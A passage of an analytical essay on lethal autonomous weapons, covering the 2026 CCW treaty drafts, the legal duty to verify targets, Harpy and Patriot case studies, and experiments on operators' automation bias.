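States that preferred "and" did not want to regulate weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. For example, a missile that homes in on a truck chosen by a pilot engages its target autonomously, so a rule with "or" would cover it. States that preferred "and/or" feared that a manufacturer could escape the rules by putting a person into just one of the three functions, such as an operator who approves every box on the screen without looking.

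Sari takes this fear seriously but thinks "or" is the wrong remedy, because if people really make all the choices among targets, the machine is only attacking what they have preselected. He would return to "select and engage" and read "select" broadly enough to include identification, so that a token human contribution to one function could not exclude a weapon from the definition. This solves only part of the problem, since an operator's click is still a human intervention, however little thought goes into it, and rewording the definition doesn't establish how much thought an intervention needs.

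### Targets that people determine

The rolling text of 5 June 2026 keeps the three verbs and qualifies them in subparagraph 1A. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It doesn't count if those who plan, order or carry out the attack have determined "the specific target or group of targets".

Choosing "armoured vehicles in this square" seems to fall under the first clause, so the munition in the running example would be a lethal autonomous weapon. But if scouts have seen six armoured vehicles parked in a row, and the crew sends the munition to hit any one of them, the crew has arguably determined a specific group of targets. The same munition with the same software would then no longer count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The exclusion therefore depends on what people know and decide for a particular attack as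 well as on how engineers built the weapon.

This seems a sensible place to draw the line, but the word "group" makes it easy to move. A commander might describe an enemy battalion spread over several villages as a specific group, and the quoted words don't limit its size or how long ago anyone saw it. An earlier version, from March 2026, referred only to the "specific target(s)".

A second part of the drafts concerns what people must do with a weapon that does count. The December 2025 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to ensure it:

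- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself

The third measure resembles the French rule against weapons that rewrite their own framework. The second addresses that rule's lack of any maximum for area and time, but doesn't set one either.

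By June the wording had changed to call for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, depending on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, and it specified that this does not imply constant direct control. Several delegations found the idea too vague and doubted that it reflected existing law. Sari objects more specifically that it doesn't indicate which parts of target selection people may hand to the machine. For example, the wording doesn't specify whether a crew needs a video link.

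UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two versions after the June text, a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September. The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that week, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. The chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a characterisation of these weapons and a requirement for human control and judgement, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

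At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also describes the report as "significantly watered down". The June wording is therefore good evidence of the definition states were negotiating, but not of what they agreed.

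Turkey interpreted the result narrowly. According to a separate United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

Even before the final week, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military however they are used. A civilian bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, can stop being a military objective before a weapon finds it.

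### What the November conference decided

The experts' report went to a Review Conference of the convention, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The Irish-led proposal was for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites a Guardian report.

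The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed through the last night. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

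States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument could be a binding protocol, which any state can still block, or a document with no legal force. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) emphasizes Russia's objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American opposition as well.

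Opponents mainly argue that the law already covers these weapons. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States largely prefers that states set their own controls in line with the law of armed conflict. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty, and Britain did not back the Irish statement.

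Supporters answer that autonomous weapons raise new problems that general rules don't resolve. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Seven states, including Austria, wanted a treaty within a year.

Existing law applies, as Russia says and the December text affirms. But Austria's point is stronger, because lawyers who agree that the law applies still disagree about something as basic as when the crew of a munition must have finished checking its target.

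### Selection as a series of filters

Part of that disagreement comes from treating selection as a single act. In NATO's six-phase targeting cycle, described earlier, Sari sees a series of filters that gradually reduce a large number of possible targets to a few. An enemy vehicle depot would pass through them roughly like this:

1. NATO's political leadership approves sets of targets, such as armoured forces.
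2. Analysts find the depot and describe what it does and why it matters.
3. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent.
4. Staff and lawyers decide whether the depot is a lawful target. It can then go on the list of valid targets or on one with restrictions, and a separate no-strike list protects places that forces must not attack.
5. Planners rank it against other targets, and the commander approves a final list.
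6. Just before the attack, the unit confirms that what it is about to hit really is the depot. Soldiers call this positive identification.

Software already helps at every stage, but Sari finds no system that runs the whole sequence. A weapon in flight is especially unlikely to run it all, because it has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters.

People applied the outer filters when they decided that armoured vehicles were worth attacking and that this square was a good place to look for them. Designers or planners also set the confidence a match must reach. The software applies the remaining filters by detecting objects, keeping those that match, ranking them if there are several, and following one until the strike. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon.

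That accurately describes how armed forces work, but anyone who wants to play down a weapon's autonomy could misuse it, because somebody at headquarters has always taken part in the selection. A useful test is which filter reduced the candidates to one particular object. If the munition attacks the first vehicle that matches, recognition does this, and little choice remains. If the munition compares two candidates and picks one, the decision function does. Situation assessment can also do it, as when the software rejects one of two vehicles because its crew is surrendering. No single function always amounts to selecting the target, so a law that regulated only the "decision" could miss a weapon whose classifier makes the choice.

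### What does the duty to verify require?

The duty to verify a target, one of the precautions described earlier, comes from Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Sari divides it into four elements:

| Element | What somebody has to find out about the munition's target |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | What do sensors, scouts and other sources show about the vehicle and its surroundings? |
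| Reliability assessment | How far can anyone trust that information? |
| Legal characterisation | Is the vehicle a military objective, and does any rule protect it? |
| Individuation | Is the vehicle that the munition is about to hit the one that these answers describe? |

The last element follows from the wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not a class of objects. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) is a shorter version of Sari's argument. In it, he points out that even if rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, this doesn't establish that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

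Courts have taken the same approach. When Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appealed against his conviction for attacks on Sarajevo, the UN tribunal required a case-by-case distinction between military and civilian targets and refused to judge the attacks by the character of the zones where they happened. A crew could not make its attack lawful by declaring the whole square a military area.

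The duty also lasts until the strike. The British military manual tells staff to keep reviewing target lists as new information arrives, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals make clear that putting something on an approved list is not enough.

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires it to be more likely than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks the necessary level of certainty depends on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do.

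In the earlier recognition example, a match alone from the lenient detector would fail even the Norwegian standard, because only 32 percent of its alarms were right when 10 of the 1,000 objects were targets. The strict detector would pass in the same conditions, with 88 percent of its alarms right, but would fail if only one object were a target, because the figure would drop to 41 percent. The same munition could therefore meet the standard in one square and fail it in the next without any change to its software.

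### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari applies the four elements to two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, flies to a set area and searches for radar emissions. It compares each signal with its library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at the radar if the signal matches. If the radar stops emitting before impact, Harpy aborts the attack. The crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

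Before launch, people make the legal characterisation by deciding that hostile air-defence radars of these types are military objectives. They also build the library and set the required level of confidence. Harpy then gathers information, assesses how well a signal matches the library, and singles out one emitter.

Sari considers the machine's share modest for two reasons. The signal Harpy detects is what puts the radar in the category, so the match leaves little room for interpretation. Harpy also attacks as soon as it has confirmed the match, so it doesn't have to track a target for long.

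SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that compares camera images with learned descriptions of target types. In normal use, a pilot assigns each bomb a target. The manufacturer says that the user decides whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target, and that a later version might choose the substitute automatically. Sari imagines a weapon of this kind searching an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose locations aren't known in advance. It would rank what it finds, divide its attack among several targets and track each until the strike.

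People still decide which classes are lawful targets, but the machine does more than Harpy in three ways:

- It relies on substitutes for the legally relevant feature, because an image of a gun barrel is less direct evidence than a hostile radar signal.
- It has to follow a vehicle between detection and impact, and could lose it or switch to another.
- If it adjusts its own profiles or thresholds as it learns, it begins to change the legal category that people gave it.

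The first difference is serious because, in Shaya's experiments, a network appeared to recognise vehicles but relied heavily on the ground around them. The bomb is autonomous under the June text only in this imagined use. In normal use, the pilot has determined the specific target, so the exclusion applies.

### Can a commander finish verifying before launch?

The ICRC and Sari give opposite answers. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without them, so they must make the determinations beforehand. Users must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for all foreseeable changes.

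The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under strict limits. It would restrict the types of target, the area and the duration, and would keep these weapons away from civilians. Armed forces already do much of this. They use most such weapons where there are no civilians, against missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

Sari replies that nobody can complete the verification at activation, because there is no particular vehicle to verify yet. He adds several further arguments:

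- Technical and legal tasks don't separate neatly. A machine that gathers data and matches it to a profile is already doing part of what the duty requires.
- The ICRC itself insists that attackers keep collecting and evaluating information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. After activation, only the machine can do this.
- If people alone may make every legal determination, and the last one can't happen until the weapon has found something, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. The ICRC doesn't believe that, since it wants to ban only some of them.

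Sari concludes that the law binds people but does not forbid them to carry out their duty through a machine, provided the machine performs its share as well as the law would require of a person. If a human check is feasible and would be more reliable, the attacker must include it, other things being equal. But if the check would slow the attack until it achieved almost nothing, he thinks the attacker may leave all four elements to a sufficiently capable machine.

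The same question of timing arises for proportionality. Nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders before knowing which vehicle the munition will hit and who is near it. After activation, the weapon can handle this in three ways. It can refer the assessment to a person, which takes time and a working link. It can make the assessment itself, which most experts consider beyond current systems. Or it can abort the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be harmed, which would rule out attacking a tank parked beside a farmhouse.

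Sari's third argument is weaker than it looks, because a commander can in principle verify targets in advance if the setting is so controlled that it makes no legal difference which one is struck. For example, a commander who knows that every vehicle in a closed stretch of desert belongs to the enemy and is a lawful target doesn't need to know which one the munition will hit. The captain of a ship reasons in roughly the same way before switching on Phalanx in an empty sea. Outside such settings, Sari is right that something remains to be checked, and that a commander who launches and stops watching has left the check to the software.

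Sari's account also has a gap, because he treats the legal characterisation as complete once people have approved a category. That works well for a hostile radar, but an armoured vehicle whose crew is surrendering still belongs to the approved category and matches the profile. A system can correctly single out the vehicle without detecting that the law now protects its crew. Somebody or something has to repeat the legal characterisation for this vehicle, which requires situation assessment as well as recognition.

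The two positions would lead to different decisions about the square. Under the ICRC's standard, a mistaken attack on a tractor is one of the possible strikes, so the crew may launch only if it has good grounds to rule that out. Under Sari's, the crew could lawfully launch with tractors present if the software verified each target with the certainty the law requires, no better human check was feasible, and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm of relying on the machine. His standard seems closer to how the law treats human error, since soldiers may also attack on reasonable but mistaken beliefs. But the ICRC's limits are the safer guide for now, because there is hardly any evidence that software can meet the human standard outside simple settings.

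The June text did not settle the dispute. It required "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari reads this as requiring a person to be accountable for the assessment, but the words could equally mean that a person must carry it out.

### Four weapons compared

The breakdown shows where four weapons differ, although people often describe them all with the same word:

| Weapon | Recognition | Situation assessment | Decision | Communication | Who picks the particular target? |
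|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar | Seeker homes in on the radar's signal | People, before launch | People choose the radar | Not needed after launch | A person |
| Phalanx | Gun detects and tracks incoming objects | Gun evaluates the threat, after the crew has judged the setting | Gun, by preset rules | Crew can watch and stop it | The gun |
| Harpy | Munition matches signals to a library | People, before launch; afterwards almost none | Munition attacks a match | No human confirmation of the match | The munition |
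| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Reportedly able to attack without it | Not established |

The anti-radiation missile and Harpy both home in on radar signals, but somebody has already chosen the radar the missile will attack, while Harpy may find one that nobody knew about. The June exclusion would remove the missile from the definition but keep Harpy in it. If the user widened the missile's search to let it attack any radar of a given type in an area, the missile would become much like Harpy.

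Phalanx and Harpy both pick the particular target, but a Phalanx crew has far more control. The crew is watching, the gun protects only the area around the ship, and its target is usually a missile with nobody inside. Harpy homes in on radar signals, which can't be used to tell who is standing beside the antenna. How much control people have therefore depends only partly on the machine's role in selecting the target.

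Many people cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, as the first autonomous weapon to have hunted human beings. The claim goes back to a UN panel of experts, which reported in March 2021 on the use of these munitions against retreating forces in Libya a year earlier. The panel credited them with a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

If the panel was right, the weapon could find a target after launch without further help. That doesn't establish that the operators used this capability in a particular attack, or that the software rather than a person picked whoever was hit. Sari adds that, even at face value, the account doesn't show that the munition developed and validated its own targets, as a headquarters would. At most, it could support a division of work like Harpy's, in which people choose the category and the machine chooses the individual target. To establish even that,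 an investigator would need evidence of the mode the operators used, such as a flight record or testimony from the unit that launched the munition.

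## Does a person who supervises or approves the machine control the choice?

Adding an approval step puts the munition outside the scope of the latest treaty drafts, because an operator makes the final choice among targets. But the operator may not control that choice. Like the commander whose software missed six people near a vehicle, the operator usually sees only what the weapon's own recognition and assessment provide.

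An operator can improve on the machine by using independent information, such as a call from a scout who can see the vehicle, or by reinterpreting the same data, such as by studying the picture and noticing that the "armoured vehicle" is a tractor. An operator who sees only a symbol on a map, and has no other source, can do neither.

In the recognition example, the lenient detector raised 9.5 true alarms and 19.8 false ones on average. Suppose that an operator now has to approve each strike. The operators' error rates here are invented:

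| What the operator does | Real targets approved | Mistakes approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Rejects 10% of false alarms and 1% of true ones | 9.4 | 17.8 | 35% |
| Rejects 80% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 9.0 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Rejects 80% of false alarms and 45% of true ones | 5.2 | 4.0 | 57% |

A person approves every strike in all four rows, so we learn little from knowing that an operator is present unless we also measure how many false alarms the operator catches.

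### Automation at each stage

In 1978 the engineer Thomas Sheridan published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 5 the computer proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) describes how researchers later applied the scale separately to four stages of handling information: perception, analysis, decision-making and action. This extension is usually credited to Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens.

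Rating each stage separately brings out a difference that a single level would hide:

| Stage | Munition with an approval step | Drone whose pilot does the searching |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | High: software points the camera and finds objects | Low: the pilot steers the camera |
| Analysis | High: software classifies the vehicle and counts the people nearby | Low: the pilot works out what the vehicle is and who is nearby |
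| Decision | Level 5: software proposes a vehicle and waits for approval | Level 5: the same |
| Action | High: software flies the attack | High: the same |

The pilot of the second weapon knows the road before the software proposes anything, while the munition's operator knows only what the software has picked out. A rule based only on who approves the strike would treat the two weapons alike despite this difference.

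### Who can take control from whom?

Tessier and Dehais ask who has authority over a particular resource, such as the steering. By their definition, one agent has authority over a resource with respect to another if it can control the resource to the other's detriment. They distinguish three levels of authority. An agent with access can only use the resource, and one with pre-emptability can also take it from the other agent whenever it needs to. The highest level is the control guarantee, which the munition acquires when its link fails.

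The effect of each party's strength of control depends on the other's. If the operator and the munition both have only access to the steering, each must wait for the other to release it. If both can pre-empt, they can keep taking the steering from each other indefinitely, which may be dangerous in a dive. An operator's veto works only if the munition has no control guarantee at that moment.

An operator also has to notice that there is something to veto. At ISAE, a French aerospace institute, 13 people each supervised a ground robot that was searching for targets. When the robot detected one, the person had to take over the steering and identify the target on the video. The experimenters then triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure made the robot drive back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the steering mode blinked from "manual" to "supervised",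 and the words "Back to base" appeared.

Nine of the 13 didn't understand what was happening. Eye-tracking showed that they hadn't looked at any of the three signs, and they kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to leave. Tessier and Dehais call this attentional tunnelling, which means focusing too much on one display or task and missing information that might change your mind.

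In a second experiment with 11 people, a message about the battery replaced the video on the screen for four seconds. Nine people immediately gave control back to the robot. The other two said they had understood but thought they had enough time left.

The groups were small, so with 9 out of 13, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. The robot was also right to turn back, whereas the greater danger with a weapon is that the machine is wrong. Still, the people in the first experiment could see the information and controlled the steering, and most of them missed the information only because their attention was elsewhere. A munition's operator concentrating on keeping a vehicle in the picture could miss a warning about people beside it in the same way.

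### Do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot's worthless advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

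| | Experiment 1 (135 people, in a laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than guessing. This is because when someone is right 65 percent of the time and a random adviser disagrees, the adviser is right in only about 35 percent of those cases. Anyone who always gave way would therefore score about 35 percent in those cases.

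Participants followed the robot even though it had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people deferred 67.9 percent of the time to a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1 percent of the time to a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box. When the robot agreed with participants, they became about 16 percentage points more confident in their answer, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

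The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. Participants had to rely on memory because nothing in the picture showed which symbol it had carried. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so the results can't separate trust in machines from ordinary deference to a second opinion.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from a 2022 survey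 in nine countries.

When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it in 8.3 percent of trials and civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Much of the apparent trust in machines may therefore be deference to any adviser.

Both figures are far below those of Holbrook and colleagues, partly because the two teams counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the person and the AI disagreed, while the West Point figures appear to cover every trial with wrong AI advice, including those in which the person had already given the same wrong answer. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If those scores are a fair guide, the rates among disagreements alone would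 be very roughly 11 percent for cadets and 35 percent for civilians.

The rest of the gap may come from differences in what people could check. In the easier rounds, they could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the advice was wrong. When people can check advice this way, they do improve on a faulty machine, as the cadets did in most cases.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues point to the cadets' military training and education in AI, but nobody assigned people to West Point at random. With two possible answers, a score of 52 percent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for skill only partly accounts for this. The cadets also all attended an American academy and took the test three years later.

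Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This seems too high, because the advice was correct in only about half the trials, and people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The researchers define "following" as switching to the AI's answer, so the 45 percent probably includes trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The study is much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

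The 2022 survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more likely to change their answers after AI advice. The predicted chance of a change was about 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure of combat. The Patriot air defence system provides the best-documented cases of trained crews acting on a machine's mistake. In the shootdown of the British Tornado described earlier, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew launched in what they believed was self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found eight contributory factors.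 They fall under all four functions:

| Function | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly had a fault that its crew didn't know about. |
| Situation assessment | The Patriot crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats, not those specific to Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. |
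| Decision | They had about one minute. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. |
| Communication | Their own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. |

The crew did check, by sending the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, and got no reply. But the software already used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the check gave them no independent evidence. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used.

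The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its normal connection to headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) concluded that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units" and recommended manual operation.

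Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. This time more people took part in the decision. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the aircraft and also took it for a missile. The reports made all three teams "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

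The three teams' agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been. The command centre had heard from the first battery before it judged the track, and both batteries operated the same kind of system, which could misread the same flight path in the same way. The munitions that shared a false report of a tractor made a similar error.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, two of them against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. The two mistakes amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up nearly a fifth of the engagements because real targets were so rare.

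Hawley traces the crews' behaviour to decisions made years before. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crews, without working out what the rest would involve or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The training consisted largely of drills, and the army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley concludes that the operators had largely done what they learned from their training and the Patriot culture.

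No one was punished for shooting down the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew that fired had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and found no negligence. Central Command took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18 either. These findings seem fair to the crews, but they hold nobody responsible for the broad criteria or the training that made the mistakes likely.

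The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also recognised that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic mode, and it judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. People also made mistakes without the Patriot's software. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

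### When software proposes the targets

A Patriot operator deals with one track at a time. Decision-support systems are used earlier, when staff are choosing what to attack, and can propose targets faster than people used to examine them.

The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the staff time. Much of the old work was probably searching and copying, which software can take over without harm, but the figures don't show how much of it was checking.

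In the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to speed up targeting, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues take this from a Bloomberg report, which said that people still made the decisions and that information that used to take hours or days reached senior commanders within minutes. How fast the information arrived does not show how long a commander spent on each target, or whether anyone looked at evidence from outside the system.

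Israel's use of such software in Gaza is more controversial. Its Habsora system, known in English as the Gospel, recommends targets, and its Lavender system helps search databases of suspected fighters. It is well established that Israel has used both, but accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. Early press reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a name. The Israeli army has said that its systems are tools for analysts, who must verify targets independently.

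Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviewers spent only seconds on each name were probably wrong. They cite later reporting in The Washington Post and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. This would move responsibility from the reviewer to whoever set the threshold. But hasty checking and a low threshold could both have contributed, since a low threshold sends more doubtful names to reviewers and so makes hasty checking more dangerous. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know the threshold, the time spent on each name and the share of names that reviewers rejected.

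### What would make approval a real check?

The evidence is strongest for giving supervisors independent information. The RAF inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed that a supposed missile carried the marking of a friendly track. The officer had a different view of the same events, but the warning came too late.

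For the munition, this means giving the operator the raw picture and a second source, such as a scout or another kind of sensor, in addition to the label. Neither the inquiries nor the experiments directly tested the effect of a second source by giving one to some operators and not to others.

Giving people more time, a popular proposal, probably helps only if they can use it to learn something. The RAF inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people could study the picture for as long as they liked but still gave way about two thirds of the time, because the picture contained nothing that could settle the question. The cadets, who had only a few seconds but also had a guide for comparison, did much better. Waiting is also far more dangerous when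 a missile is approaching than when a munition is circling above a parked vehicle.

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The cadets' results are consistent with a large benefit, but the Patriot cases show that training people to trust a system can do harm. Hawley recommended more expert crews, and the Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. A short course on AI may be a poor substitute, if the curve in the 2022 survey is right.

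Some people take a system's reliability into account when they are told about it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. This information made almost no difference to the civilian group. It described the adviser only in general terms. A confidence score for each vehicle might have a different effect, and would mislead the operator if it was badly calibrated.

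Better software will not remove the problem, and may make operators more likely to trust the machine when it is wrong. A 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correctly marked targets in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

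Armed forces could therefore test the operator and the software together. They could mix known false alarms, such as mislabelled pictures of tractors, into exercises and record how many each operator rejects. They would have to do the same with real targets, because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The first table uses invented figures for these two rejection rates. A commander who knew the measured rates could estimate how much the approval step helps in a particular square.
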